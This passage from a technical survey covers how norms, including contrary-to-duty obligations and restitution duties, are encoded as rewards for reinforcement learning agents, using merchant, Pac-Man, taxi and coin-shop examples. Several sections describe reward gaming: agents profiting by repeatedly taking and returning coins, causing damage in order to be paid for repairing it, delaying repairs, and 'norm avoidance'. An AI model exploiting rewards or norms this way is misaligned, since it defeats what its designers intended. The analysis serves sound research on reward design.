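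The penalty for keeping the goods is 24 times the penalty for entering danger because it has to outweigh the value of the goods, while the penalty for entering danger only has to outweigh the extra resources on the dangerous route. The larger penalty doesn't mean that keeping the goods is the more serious wrong. A merchant with a valuable enough load would still fight and accept the penalty, like the company that collected records illegally because filtering them out cost more.

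### This merchant needs no memory

The automata for the two pacifist norms store no information from one step to the next. Each formula describes a single step, so its automaton has only a waiting state and a violated state, and the reset always returns it to waiting. Adding the automata to the merchant's state therefore changes nothing, and a designer could write the same reward without temporal logic:

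R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − 5 × D(s) − 120 × K(s, a)

Here R is the trading reward. D is 1 in a dangerous area and 0 elsewhere, and K is 1 if the merchant is under attack in a dangerous area and does anything but unload its goods. This reward is Markovian, because the current state shows the danger and the attack, and the action shows whether the merchant unloads. The 2022 formulas therefore failed because each one only divides runs into acceptable and unacceptable ones, not because of a lack of memory. The two penalties rank staying out of danger first, entering and unloading when attacked second, and entering and fighting last.

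A small change to the norms would make memory necessary. Suppose a merchant who has entered a dangerous area must report the bandits on reaching the market. Two merchants with the same goods can be in the same state at the market even if only one came through danger. A suitable violation specification would be "eventually, in danger and eventually (at the market and not reporting)". Its automaton has a third state, a violation record, for the time between the danger and the market.

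### Finding the weights

Neufeld and colleagues found the penalties of 5 and 120 by trial and error. In 2025, Neufeld and colleagues introduced *ordered normative restraining bolts*, in which the designer ranks the norms and an algorithm computes the penalties. They treat the task as multi-objective reinforcement learning, where each step produces a list of rewards instead of a single number. The merchant's list contains −1 for each norm it violates at that step, 0 for each other norm, and its trading reward. Multiplying each norm's entry by a weight and adding up the list gives a single reward, which matches the 2024 reward when the weights are 5 and 120.

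The algorithm finds the weights in three stages.

1. It computes all the policies that are optimal under at least one choice of positive weights. These policies form part of what mathematicians call a *convex hull*. The method is a form of value iteration, which repeatedly applies the Bellman equation, but it keeps a whole set of value lists for each state instead of one number.
2. From these it selects the policy that best respects the ranking, using a lexicographic order with trading last.
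3. It uses linear programming to find the smallest total weight at which the selected policy beats every other policy in the set by at least a small margin.

The last stage is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose the set contains four policies, and ignore discounting.

| Policy | Dangerous areas entered | Refusals to hand over goods | Trading return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over in one area, avoid the other | 1 | 0 | 40 |
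| Hand over in both areas | 2 | 0 | 43 |
| Fight in one area, avoid the other | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Fight in both areas | 2 | 2 | 110 |

Let v be the weight for entering an area and w the weight for refusing. The policy in the top row scores 40 − v. Handing over in both areas scores 43 − 2v, so the top-row policy beats it if v is above 3. Fighting in one area scores 100 − v − w, so the top-row policy beats it if w is above 60. With such weights, the top-row policy also beats fighting in both areas. The smallest weights are therefore just above 3 for v and just above 60 for w.

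In the actual game, the algorithm computed weights of 2.9 for entering danger and 67.7 for not handing over the goods. The game again made the merchant move towards the market, and the merchant again handed over its goods in the first area and avoided the second. The ranking of these two norms makes no difference, presumably because staying out of danger satisfies both and handing over the goods takes no longer than fighting. The computed weights are little more than half the penalties from 2024, but they are barely large enough, so the designer would have to compute them again if prices at the market rose.

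### What the method guarantees

Neufeld and colleagues prove that if every state offers at least one action that is best for all the norms at once, some policy minimises the violations of every norm. If the norms conflict, there may be no such policy, but there is always one that respects the ranking. They also prove that, under the computed weights, every optimal policy respects the ranking.

These results apply to optimal policies, which an agent that is still learning may not have. They also discount violations, so later ones count less. With γ = 0.9, one violation at step 1 counts as 0.9, while two at step 10 count as about 0.70 together. A policy with more violations can therefore rank higher if they happen late enough.

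The guarantee is compatible with the earlier result that an agent facing a finite penalty will accept a small enough risk, because the algorithm computes its weights for one particular environment with finitely many states and actions. Such an environment has only finitely many deterministic, memoryless policies, so the differences in risk between them can't be arbitrarily small, and large enough weights can outweigh any gain from trading. The designer therefore needs to know the environment's transition probabilities to run value iteration, even though the merchant can learn by trial and error.

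### Conflicting and changing norms

In another test, the merchant's highest priority was to reach the market before sunset, and its second was to avoid dangerous areas. The two norms conflict because the only way to the market leads through a dangerous area. With only the norm against entering dangerous areas, the merchant circled near its home until the episode ended. With both norms, it passed through the first dangerous area, avoided the second and reached the market in time.

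The computed weights were 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering danger, so the deadline norm has the lower weight despite its higher priority. This is probably because the merchant already has a reason to reach the market, where it sells its goods, and needs little extra incentive to get there, while its trading rewards give it a reason to enter the second dangerous area. The weights therefore don't measure how important each norm is.

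The merchant learns separate estimates for each norm, so a designer can also suspend a norm by setting its weight to zero, and restore it later. The linear program may need to be solved again, but the computationally intensive first stage doesn't need to be repeated. In a test, the merchant was forbidden to cut wood, but after 15 steps it gained permission to cut wood if it was carrying none. The permission cancelled the 88.1 penalty for cutting wood by adding an equal reward. The merchant left the first tree alone, cut the second and then cut no more.

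This flexibility is useful for contrary-to-duty obligations. If the designer lifted the ban on dangerous areas, the merchant would still have to hand over its goods when attacked. As with the warning signs at the cottage, this obligation would no longer be contrary-to-duty, but the designer would not need to rewrite its formula. However, the merchant's estimates assume that it will follow its old policy after the next action. Choosing actions by the new weighted sum can improve on that policy under the new norms, but it may not produce the best policy without further training.

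A ranking also can't cover circumstances its designer did not foresee. Tulcan's TU Wien thesis, *Built to Behave* (2026), therefore adds a version that derives norms from human values and permits a violation whenever those values justify it.

### The cost of exact weights

The convex hull may contain as many policies as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states, so four actions and 20 states could give about 1.1 trillion policies. The automata multiply the number of states, although the algorithm can skip combinations that never occur.

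Neufeld and colleagues call the computation for the pacifist norms fairly trivial. The conflict between the deadline and the ban was much harder. Finding its two weights took about two and a half hours on one processor core and, by their account, up to 256 GB of memory. In that later work, they searched for the merchant's weights by testing samples instead, and found different weights that led to the same policy.

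## Pac-Man and the taxi in a hurricane: neural networks and weights

The merchant's forest is small enough for a program to compute exact penalties, though doing so for two norms could take hours. In 2026, researchers at TU Wien published two methods that avoid this computation. One trains neural networks to play the arcade game *Pac-Man*, with penalties found by search. The other uses a logic solver to check each possible action of a taxi and block those that break more norms than necessary. Both experiments include contrary-to-duty obligations.

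### One lost turn for each ghost

In Neufeld and colleagues' version of the game, Pac-Man moves through a maze of 5 by 18 cells with 55 food pellets, two ghosts and two power pellets. Pac-Man earns 10 points for each food pellet and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses 1 point with every step. If a ghost catches Pac-Man, he loses 500 points and the game ends. But eating a power pellet scares the ghosts for a while, and Pac-Man can then eat them for 200 points each, up to four times in a game.

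The hardest set of norms in the experiment has three parts:

- Pac-Man must not eat ghosts.
- If it eats a ghost, it must give up a turn by standing still.
- It must eat a ghost before its score reaches 100.

The duty to stand still is the contrary-to-duty obligation. The duty to eat a ghost early is an achievement obligation, with a deadline of 100 points instead of a number of hours. Pac-Man gains 9 points for each step on which it eats a pellet, so twelve such steps in a row take it past the deadline. This duty contradicts the ban on eating ghosts and has priority over it. The best Pac-Man can do is eat one ghost before the deadline, stand still once and leave the other ghosts alone.

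The conflict also lets the experiment test the obligation to give up a turn after eating a ghost. When the ban was the only norm, trained agents ate fewer than one ghost in a hundred games, so that obligation would almost never have applied. Requiring agents to eat one ghost early forces the violation, much as Shea-Blymyer and Abbas forced their drone off course.

### Automata as inputs to a network

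Basic Q-learning's table of estimates would be far too large here, since the 55 pellets alone allow up to 2⁵⁵ (about 36 quadrillion) combinations of eaten and uneaten pellets. A *deep Q-network* (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network that takes a description of the state and outputs an estimate for each action. Neufeld and colleagues also used *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly and limits how much each update can change them.

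The description consists of 83 features of the game, such as the ghosts' positions and the score, followed by the states of the norms' automata. Each automaton state has its own input, which is 1 if the automaton is in that state and 0 otherwise. For example, if the automaton for the early meal can be waiting, pending or violated, the network receives 0, 1, 0 while the meal is still due.

This lets a network represent additional norms much more compactly than a table can. Three automata with three states each would multiply the entries in a table by 27, but they add only nine inputs to a network. The network may still need more training to learn what those inputs mean.

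The automaton for the lost turn stores nothing between steps because its formula, like those for the pacifist merchant, describes a single step. The labels must therefore show, at the step when Pac-Man should stand still, that it has just eaten a ghost. Of the three automata, only the one for the early meal needs to store anything between steps.

### Searching for the penalties

The algorithm that computed the merchant's weights would be infeasible in this maze, so Neufeld and colleagues instead treat the penalties as settings to tune. A search program picks a penalty between 50 and 5,000 for each norm. They train five policies with those penalties, play 1,000 games with each and grade the results, and the program uses the grades to choose the next penalties. They run 100 such trials for each set of norms. Training one policy for 20 million steps takes about five hours on one processor core,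 so a full search at that length needs roughly 2,500 core-hours.

The best grade in a search partly reflects luck, so for the final evaluation the researchers trained 20 new policies with the chosen penalties and played 10,000 games with each. The table gives averages per game, except for the share of games won.

| Agent | Ghosts eaten | Turns not given up | Early meal missed | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
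| DQN without norms | 3.71 | 3.43 | 0.65 | 84% |
| DQN with all three norms | 0.86 | 0.0 | 0.12 | 77% |
| PPO without norms | 3.64 | 3.39 | 0.73 | 85% |
| PPO with all three norms | 1.10 | 0.0032 | 0.03 | 90% |

Some of the improvement in the third column comes from agents eating fewer ghosts, since each ghost eaten creates only one duty to stand still. But the rate per ghost also fell sharply. Agents without norms kept moving after more than nine in ten of the ghosts they ate, while PPO agents with the norms did so after about one in 340. The DQN agents averaged 0.0, although they ate about 172,000 ghosts between them.

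However, the contrary-to-duty obligation was easy, because the agent loses only one point by standing still and the smallest penalty in the search range was 50. The merchant, by contrast, had to give up its whole load.

The conflict between the other two norms was harder to learn. Without the lost turn, DQN agents missed the early meal in 41% of games and won only 18%, though the researchers had tuned those penalties for PPO. A network that received images of the screen instead of the 83 features learned the ban and the early meal separately, but training failed whenever a set of norms included both. Neufeld and colleagues attribute the failure to the delay between passing up a ghost and receiving the penalty at 100 points. So the success with the lost turn depends on features that people selected.

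### The car that stays in the garage

To grade a policy, the search needs a rule for weighing one norm against another. The 2025 algorithm for the merchant used a strict lexicographic order, in which no gain on a lower norm can justify any loss on a higher one. Neufeld and colleagues object with the example of a self-driving car whose most important norm is to avoid collisions. Under a strict order, the car never leaves the garage, whatever its owner asks, because every trip carries some risk of a collision and staying put carries none.

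Shakerinava and colleagues take the same feature as an axiom, which they call Safety First. Let o† be a catastrophic outcome, and let p and q be any two lotteries over safe outcomes. Then for every ε above 0,

ε · o† + (1 − ε) · p is worse than q.

A plan with any chance of catastrophe, however small, is therefore worse than every safe plan. The car stays in the garage only because the garage is safer than every road. The axiom is less restrictive when no option is completely safe. In an example from the paper, an agent gives up a high reward to reduce its risk, but takes the more rewarding of two equally risky routes.

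Neufeld and colleagues build a softer rule from a 1983 theorem by Sherali and Soyster. Number the objectives from 0, the least important, to k, the most important, and let xᵢ measure how well a policy does on objective i. If some policy is best in the lexicographic order, there is a threshold b₀ such that, for every b of at least b₀, the same policy also maximises

x₀ + b · x₁ + b² · x₂ + … + bᵏ · xₖ

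For the car, let x₁ be the probability of avoiding a collision, and let x₀ be 1 if it makes the trip and 0 if it stays parked. Staying parked scores b. Driving with a collision probability of p scores b(1 − p) + 1. The car stays parked if b is above 1/p, so with a collision risk of one in a million, b must be above a million.

The softer rule deliberately uses a smaller b. Under this rule, a policy's grade is its average game score, as a fraction of the highest possible score, plus a term for each norm. That term is b raised to the norm's rank, multiplied by the fraction of possible violations the policy avoided. Two norms may share a rank. With b = 10, the value used in the search, one percentage point of compliance with a norm counts as much as ten percentage points on a norm one rank below.

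Neufeld and colleagues tested the effect of b on a set of norms that permitted blue ghosts but not orange ones and ranked the early meal first. Raising b brought only marginal improvements in the early meal but considerably more violations of the ban on orange ghosts. A value of b that suits Pac-Man would be reckless elsewhere. With b = 10, the car would accept any trip with a collision risk below one in ten. The designer therefore has to decide how much risk is acceptable when setting b.

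### Finding the best policy and ranking the rest

A weighted sum can select the same best policy as a strict order but rank the other policies differently. Skalse and Abate prove that one Markovian reward can reproduce a ranking based on several objectives only if the ranking amounts to a weighted sum of the objectives' rewards. The theorem resembles the economist John Harsanyi's result that, under certain conditions, a group's preferences must be a weighted sum of its members' preferences. The grade for Pac-Man amounts to a weighted sum, so a single reward could express it over states that include the automata, apart from the effect of discounting.

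A strict order fails the test unless the objectives are in effect the same, exact opposites or indifferent between all policies. The car shows why. Suppose it can charge its battery in the garage, which is a low-priority goal, and compare three policies:

1. Stay parked and charge.
2. Stay parked without charging.
3. Charge, but with a small probability ε drive out and risk a collision.

A strict order ranks the three policies this way for every ε above 0. Suppose instead that a weighted sum adds c for charging and subtracts wε for the risk, ignoring any benefit from the drive. The first policy then beats the second only if c is positive, and the second beats the third only if wε is greater than c. Whatever the weights, the third policy therefore outranks the second once ε is below c/w.

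The merchant's weights are consistent with this result because they only had to make the right policy score higher than finitely many deterministic ones. Skalse and Abate also rank policies that choose actions at random, and the risks of these policies can differ by arbitrarily small amounts.

The distinction matters in *Pac-Man* because all the trained agents are imperfect and someone has to choose between them. Suppose the lost turn had the highest priority and the early meal came next. A strict order would prefer DQN because it violated the lost-turn norm less often than PPO (0.0 versus 0.0032), even though it missed the early meal more than three times as often. On these two norms, the softer rule with b = 10 would prefer PPO, because it would penalize PPO by 0.08 for the turns it failed to give up but penalize DQN by 0.86 more than PPO for missed meals.

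Skalse and Abate show that Markovian rewards usually can't reproduce a threshold rule either, such as maximising one reward once another is high enough. The drone that had to avoid the playground with a probability of at least 0.75 followed such a rule.

### A taxi that counts violations

Neufeld and van Berkel, in *Normative Narrator*, need no weights. Their agent is a taxi that picks up a passenger in a small maze and drives them to a destination. Rain can develop into a hurricane, which counts as an emergency. The taxi has four duties:

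- With a passenger on board, it must be at the destination.
- If it violates that duty, it must head towards the destination.
- In an emergency, it must be in a safe place.
- If it violates that duty, it must head towards a safe place.

A shelter counts as safe, and so does home unless there is a risk of flooding. In an emergency, the taxi is also permitted not to be at the destination. The duties to head somewhere are contrary-to-duty obligations, and they guide most of what the taxi does in practice. A taxi that has just picked someone up can't already be at the destination, so an ordinary trip begins with an unavoidable violation.

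Like the merchant's normative supervisor, a logic solver checks every available action at each step. It counts the obligations and prohibitions the taxi would violate by taking each one. The taxi may choose only from the actions with the lowest count, a technique called *action masking*. If the shelter is to the west during a hurricane, driving west violates only the duty to be in a safe place, but driving east also violates the duty to head towards safety, so the solver blocks it.

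The count treats all violations as equal, so two trivial ones count as worse than one grave one. A ranking of values is used only to break ties in the count. To demonstrate such a tie, Neufeld and van Berkel removed the permission and placed the passenger's hotel to the east. Driving east and driving west then cause three violations each. The taxi drives west because its designers ranked safety above its duty to the passenger.

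They tested an agent trained for two million steps over 100 episodes, with and without the solver. The violations are averages per episode.

| Result | Without the solver | With the solver |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers delivered | 98% | 55% |
| Not in a safe place | 10.01 | 7.98 |
| Not heading towards a safe place | 6.97 | 0 |
| Not at the destination | 2.66 | 6.24 |
| Not heading towards the destination | 0.39 | 0 |

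The taxi never violated either contrary-to-duty obligation when the solver was active, but it delivered far fewer passengers. Neufeld and van Berkel explain that it sometimes waited in a safe place until the episode ran out of time. The norms require some of these failed deliveries, since a taxi should not drive through a hurricane, but the table doesn't separate them from trips that the mask merely delayed.

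### Why a fixed penalty was not enough

Violation counting corrects a flaw in an earlier method. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld (2022) used a theorem prover during training and gave the agent a fixed penalty for every action the prover found forbidden. The agent learned separate estimates for compliance and for its task. In one version it put compliance first, so the size of the penalty made no difference, because doubling it would double every policy's expected penalties without changing how the policies ranked.

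The method could not handle contrary-to-duty obligations. Suppose an agent ought to do a, ought to do b if it doesn't do a, and could also do c. The agent can take only one action at a time, so the duty to do a forbids both b and c. Both receive the same penalty, so the agent picks whichever is better for its task. Neufeld acknowledged this problem and suggested that graded penalties might solve it. A merchant trained with this method took the right route through the forest but fought the bandits instead of handing over its goods.

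A later version of the method also counts violations, with two for fighting in a dangerous area and one for handing over the goods. The agent first finds the actions that minimize the expected number of non-compliant steps over the whole run, with later steps discounted. Among those, it picks the ones with the fewest immediate violations, and only then considers its task. The merchant therefore hands over its goods. But the count only breaks ties, so the merchant would still fight if that got it out of danger sooner than negotiating, since it would then have fewer non-compliant steps.

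### What one step cannot show

Like the merchant's supervisor, the taxi's solver can't plan ahead. Neufeld gives the example of a car whose planned route crosses a private road it may not enter. A step-by-step check stops the car at the entrance and makes it turn back, whereas a car that had learned the ban in training would have chosen another route. If the road to the entrance is one-way, the car must by then violate a norm, either by trespassing or by reversing illegally.

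On one map of the merchant's game, the best plan includes an avoidable violation. The map has four dangerous areas, and the merchant can either enter the second or go around it and then have to pass through two more. The agent that minimises non-compliant steps over the whole run enters the second area and hands over its goods there. A step-by-step check would send the merchant around that area, which would lead to an extra violation.

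Masking actions and training with penalties work better together. On a tiny Pac-Man grid with one ghost, Neufeld found that masking alone reduced an ordinary agent's wins from 68.5% to 46.6%. Training with penalties alone raised them to 82%, but the agent still ate the ghost in about one game in seven. With both, it won 86.3% of games and ate the ghost in about one game in a thousand. The taxi's solver can also assign penalties during training, so the two methods can be combined there too.

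For the taxi, however, looking further ahead could make things worse. In ordinary weather, once the taxi picks up a passenger, every step before it arrives violates the duty to be at the destination. An agent whose first priority was to minimise violations over the whole run would have no reason to pick anyone up, and would stay idle like the car in the garage. The step-by-step check avoids this only because it doesn't count the violations that follow a pickup. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) studies a related problem called *norm avoidance*, in which an agent games the norms it should follow. A designer who wants the taxi to plan ahead should replace the duty to be at the destination with a duty to arrive by a deadline, and add a separate duty to accept passengers.

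## Giving back exactly what was taken: amounts that finite memory cannot hold

Pac-Man owed one turn for each ghost it ate and had to give up that turn at once. If it could eat several ghosts before standing still, the reward would depend on how many turns it still owed. Pac-Man could eat at most four ghosts in a game, so five memory states would be enough, one for each debt from zero to four. Duties of restitution often have no such ceiling. Under the U.S. Code (2016), a restitution order for lost or damaged property must require the offender to return it or, where that is impossible or inadequate, to pay an amount based on its value, so the amount owed depends on the violation.

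In a simple version, a shop has a chest of coins. At each step the agent can take a coin, return a coin, wait or leave, and leaving ends the run. It ought to take nothing, but if it takes n coins, it ought to return exactly n before it leaves. The agent has plenty of coins of its own, and the state of the shop doesn't show how many it has taken.

### Why every finite machine fails

Suppose a reward machine for this norm has K states. Consider the K + 1 histories in which the agent has taken 0, 1, 2, … or K coins and returned none. There are more histories than states, so two histories with different numbers of coins taken, i < j, must leave the machine in the same state.

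From there the agent can return i coins and leave, or return j coins and leave. Let X be the discounted reward for returning i from this point on, and Y the reward for returning j. The machine starts from the same state and reads the same events whichever history came before, so X and Y are the same after both. But the norm requires

X > Y if the agent took i coins

Y > X if the agent took j coins

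and no numbers satisfy both. Rewards for the earlier taking don't help, because they are the same for both ways of finishing and cancel, as the reward for the first choice did in Chisholm's story. A machine that distinguishes only "none", "one" and "two or more", for example, gives an agent that took five coins and returns two the same reward for its repayment as an agent that took two.

The contradiction remains if returning too much and returning the right amount are equally good, since X would then have to equal Y in one case and be less than Y in the other. It disappears only if overpaying may rank above exact repayment. Temporal logic on finite runs (LTLf) doesn't help either, because every LTLf formula has an equivalent finite automaton, so no such formula is true of exactly the runs in which the agent returns what it took.

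If the agent can never owe more than N coins, N + 1 states are enough, one for each balance from 0 to N. The same argument shows that fewer are not enough. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) describes the same limit for a task in which event A happens N times and event B must then happen N times. A reward machine exists for each N, but no single machine works for every N.

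Training episodes usually have a maximum length, which also limits the debt. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2020) prove in *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* that a finite machine can then encode any history-based reward with finitely many values. Their proof gives each possible history its own sequence of machine states. With three possible events per step and 20 steps, there are about 3.5 billion full-length histories, whereas a machine that tracks only the balance needs 21 states. Exact restitution is therefore always expressible when episodes have a maximum length, and the practical question is how large the machine must be.

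### A point for each coin

A Markovian reward can avoid memory by giving −1 for each coin taken and +1 for each coin returned. Without discounting, these rewards sum to zero once every coin is returned. In the table, the agent takes one coin per step from step 0 and, except in the last row, starts returning them immediately afterwards.

| Run | Return with γ = 1 | Return with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
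| Takes nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Takes 3, returns 3 | 0 | −0.73 |
| Takes 3, returns 2 | −1 | −1.32 |
| Takes 3, returns 5 | +2 | +0.28 |
| Takes 3, waits ten steps, returns 3 | 0 | −2.02 |

Overpaying earns more than exact repayment in both columns. An agent that has taken nothing can also earn a point for each of its own coins it drops into the chest. If the agent had no coins of its own, it couldn't overpay, and the undiscounted reward would rank partial repayments correctly. Its purse would then hold exactly what it owed, so the physical state would contain the violation record.

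Another fault in the middle column is that full repayment cancels the theft completely. A larger penalty for taking fixes this, but discounting is harder to fix. In the last column, an agent that returns all three coins after a delay scores worse than one that promptly returns two and keeps the third. To offset a delay of ten steps between taking a coin and returning it, the reward for returning would have to be 1/0.9¹⁰, or about 2.87. But any fixed reward above 1/0.9, or about 1.11, lets the agent profit by repeatedly taking a coin and returning it on the next step. Even with a reward of 1, the agent gains 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, by putting a coin of its own into the chest and taking it back ten steps later.

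### Adding a counter

Bester, Rosman and colleagues (2023), in *Counting Reward Automata*, add a fixed number of counters to a finite machine. Each counter holds a whole number that can't fall below zero. At each step, the machine reads the event and checks whether each counter is zero. From these and its current state, it determines its next state, a fixed amount to add to or subtract from each counter, and the reward. For the coins, one working state and one counter are enough:

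| Event | Coins owed | Change in coins owed | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a coin | Any number | +1 | −2 |
| Return a coin | At least 1 | −1 | +1 |
| Return a coin | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Leave | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave | At least 1 | 0 | −5 |

Without discounting, taking three coins and returning all three now scores −3, returning five scores −5, returning two scores −9 and returning none scores −11. With γ = 0.9, an agent that repays in full after the ten-step delay scores −4.73, and one that promptly returns two coins and leaves scores −6.99, so full repayment again scores higher than partial repayment. Putting coins in before taking any no longer benefits the agent, because the machine penalises any return when the agent owes nothing.

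The machine can test only whether the counter is zero, so the penalty for leaving is the same whether the agent owes one coin or 50. The agent still has a reason to repay part of the debt because each returned coin earns a point.

A counting automaton with two or more counters can carry out any computation that an ordinary program can, but it may do so awkwardly. If the agent can grab several coins at once, for example, the automaton needs a separate event for each number of coins. Donnelly and colleagues instead use the *Runtime Monitoring Language*, in which a rule can store a number from one event and require the same number later. In one of their examples, an agent that moves north by some distance must next move south by the same distance. In an experiment with amounts from 1 to 10, their agent learned to repeat an action the announced number of times for every amount. The counting automata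 they compared it with had events only for amounts up to 3 and failed on larger ones.

### Returning things in the right order

Unlike coins, the parts of a machine are not interchangeable. Suppose a technician takes a locked machine apart without permission and must reassemble it, starting with the last part removed. Counting the parts of each kind doesn't record the order in which they were removed. Nested promises have the same structure if each new promise must be kept before the earlier ones, as when someone borrows a tool for a repair they already owe and promises to return it before completing the repair.

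*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a *stack* to a reward machine. A stack is a list that the machine can read and change only at the top. The machine's next state and reward depend on its current state, the event and the top symbol. When the technician removes a part, the machine adds a symbol for it to the stack. When the technician puts back the part that matches the top symbol, the machine removes that symbol. Putting back any other part incurs a penalty.

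These pushdown reward machines can express every task that a counting automaton with one counter can, and more. Counting automata with two or more counters are even more powerful. They can handle the technician's parts by encoding the whole list as numbers, but those numbers grow very quickly.

### The price in state space

An agent can owe up to 200 coins after 200 steps. A learner with a table of estimates then needs up to 201 entries for each action in each state of the shop, one for each possible balance. If the agent can take both gold and silver coins and must return the right number of each, the two counters have up to 201², or 40,401, combinations.

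Stacks can require far more states. With two kinds of part and up to 20 parts removed, there are 2²¹ − 1, or about 2.1 million, possible stacks. Varricchione and colleagues show that the number of counter combinations also grows at least exponentially with the length of the episode when the agent must repeat a sequence made up of two symbols in reverse. With a single kind of symbol, as with coins, the number of states grows only in proportion to the length for both types of machine.

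The agent may not need to see everything the machine stores. Varricchione and colleagues define *k-policies*, which depend only on the top k symbols of the stack. With k = 1 and two kinds of part, the policy distinguishes three cases: the stack is empty, the first kind is on top, or the second kind is on top. This is enough for the technician, who must always put back the top part next. For coins, if returning one carries no penalty, the best policy needs only one bit of memory, to record whether the agent still owes any, although computing the reward requires unlimited memory.

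That changes if the agent loses a fixed number of points whenever it makes a repayment. Suppose the victim lives far away and the agent loses 4 points for making the trip, while each coin returned earns 1 and there is no penalty for leaving in debt. The trip is worthwhile for ten coins but not for two, so the agent has to know how many it owes. Varricchione and colleagues give a similar example in which an agent must clean several rooms that need different supplies, and can save trips to the storeroom if it sees the whole list. By their test, a k-policy loses nothing if all situations with the same top k symbols have the same value and the same best actions. In practice, a designer has to limit the size of the stack to run this test.

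### What agents have learned with counters and stacks

Bester and colleagues tested their automata on a small grid where the agent must visit a cell marked A until its letter changes, then visit B and C, and then visit D as many times as it visited A. One counting automaton, trained once, solved the task for every number of visits tested. Ordinary reward machines needed a separate machine and policy for each number, and more training in total. In another task, the agent had to collect a random amount of mail, make one coffee for each recipient and deliver everything. It failed immediately if it made the wrong number of coffees, much as exact restitution forbids giving back too little or too much. The counting automaton needed three working states and two counters for any amount of mail, while the equivalent reward machine grew with the maximum amount.

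Varricchione and colleagues had agents find a treasure in a maze and return by exactly the same route. All the methods that used a stack could solve a 5 by 5 maze, but only ordinary Q-learning with an agent that saw just the top symbol also solved the 10 by 10 and 20 by 20 mazes. In those larger mazes, training was too slow with a version of the technique that helped with the data-breach notice, which updated the estimates for every stack seen so far. The same technique worked very well on a delivery task with fewer possible stacks, where agents trained on four deliveries could complete eight in testing. This is encouraging for restitution, since an agent may owe more than it ever did in training.

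A recurrent neural network, which can retain information from earlier steps, is not an easy substitute for a pushdown reward machine. In a continuous environment, the agent had to touch eight numbered balls and then, in reverse order, touch another ball for each one, chosen by whether its number was odd or even. On the larger of two maps, an agent with a pushdown reward machine learned the task, but one with a recurrent network did not.

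### Keeping the account in the state

If the shop already keeps an account of the agent's debt, the designer can include the balance in the state in place of the counter. The rewards in the table above are then Markovian. The designer can also set the penalty for leaving at 5 for each coin owed, which a counting automaton can't do in one step because it can only check whether its count is zero.

*Saute RL* (2022) does something similar with a safety budget, a limit on the total cost an agent may cause. It adds the remaining budget z to the state. If a step costs l, and γ is the discount factor for costs, the next budget is

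z′ = (z − l)/γ

so it depends only on the current budget, state and action. Dividing by γ works like interest, and it allows the same budget to cover costs that arise at different times.

The account still needs unlimited memory, because without a maximum debt the state has infinitely many possible values. Donnelly and colleagues warn that standard table-based learning methods are then no longer guaranteed to find an optimal policy. A neural network can take the balance as a single number, which may help it learn but doesn't restore the guarantee.

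The agent also needs to see the monitor's state. Donnelly and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that calculated rewards from the same kind of monitor but hid its state from the agent. Without this information, the agent failed to learn the task reliably, even when the required number was fixed at 1.

### When each further offence costs more

Penalties can also depend on the number of violations instead of their size. A flat penalty needs no memory, since three violations at 10 points each add up to 30. But if the penalty is 10 points for the first offence, 20 for the second and 30 for the third, two drivers in the same place at the same speed can face different penalties for the same act because one has more past offences. The reward must therefore depend on their records.

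If the penalty stops rising after a few steps, a finite machine is enough. According to the British government's guide *Driving disqualifications*, a driver who gets 12 or more penalty points within three years can be banned for six months. A second disqualification within three years can last 12 months, and a third can last two years. Three levels are easy to store, but the machine must also discard bans that are more than three years old. If it tracks the ages of the last two bans in days, with about 1,096 values for each, it may need around 1.2 million states.

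A rule that applies only from the Mth offence onwards needs about M branches in an ordinary reward machine. Donnelly and colleagues show that counting automata do no better, because they can't compare a counter with M directly. A rule in the Runtime Monitoring Language can make the comparison in one line for any M.

If the fine keeps rising by 10 for ever, the machine must also be able to output numbers of any size. *Regular Functions, Cost Register Automata, and Generalized Min-Cost Problems* (2011) defines *cost register automata*, which can calculate a cost from stored numbers. One register could hold the latest fine and another the total so far. A designer could also put the number of offences in the state. According to *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026), adding information to the state helps with such nonlinear criteria, where the overall cost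 isn't proportional to the total.

Mellema and Dignum (2022) explain in *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* that earlier logics based on violations often recorded only whether a situation violated a norm, so they couldn't represent someone breaking the same norm twice. Their logic labels each violation with the time it occurred. In their example, people in a plaza must not litter, and anyone who does must pick up the litter or pay a fine. Each thrown can creates a new violation, and the logic compares the number of repairs with the number of violations still unrepaired. If someone throws three cans and picks up two, one violation remains.

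Their logic handles debts due in the future less well. It allows only one current deadline for each norm, so a tenant has no obligation to pay June's rent until they have paid May's or missed its deadline.

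## Repair with no deadline: infinite runs and discounted rewards

Unlike the tenant's rent, some duties of repair have no due date. Suppose an agent must not cause damage, and if it does, it must eventually repair it. The second duty is contrary-to-duty, and LTL can express it as G(damage → F repair), where G means "always" and F means "eventually".

No finite beginning of an infinite run is enough to violate this formula, because however long the damage has lasted, the agent could still repair it at the next step. A violation requires damage followed by infinitely many steps without a repair, so there is never a step at which the violation is certain and a penalty can be applied. Runs that end avoid this problem because their last step acts as a deadline.

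### Why delay pays

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the only nonzero reward is −10, received when the agent makes the repair. The discounted return is −10 for repairing now, −9 for repairing at the next step, and 0 for never repairing, so the optimal policy is never to repair.

Allowing only policies that obey the norm doesn't help much. None of them is the best, since waiting one more step before repairing always reduces the loss of reward a little. An agent that repairs with a probability of 1% at each step complies with probability 1 and loses about 0.92 in expected discounted reward. With a probability of 0.1%, the loss falls to about 0.10, and the damage lasts 1,000 steps on average.

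### Paying for repairs or charging for delay

A designer could pay the agent for each repair. A payment of 12 leaves a profit of 2, so the agent repairs damage at once. But it now also has a reason to cause damage. If it breaks something at step 0, repairs it at step 1 and continues in this way, it earns

2 × (0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + …) ≈ 9.5

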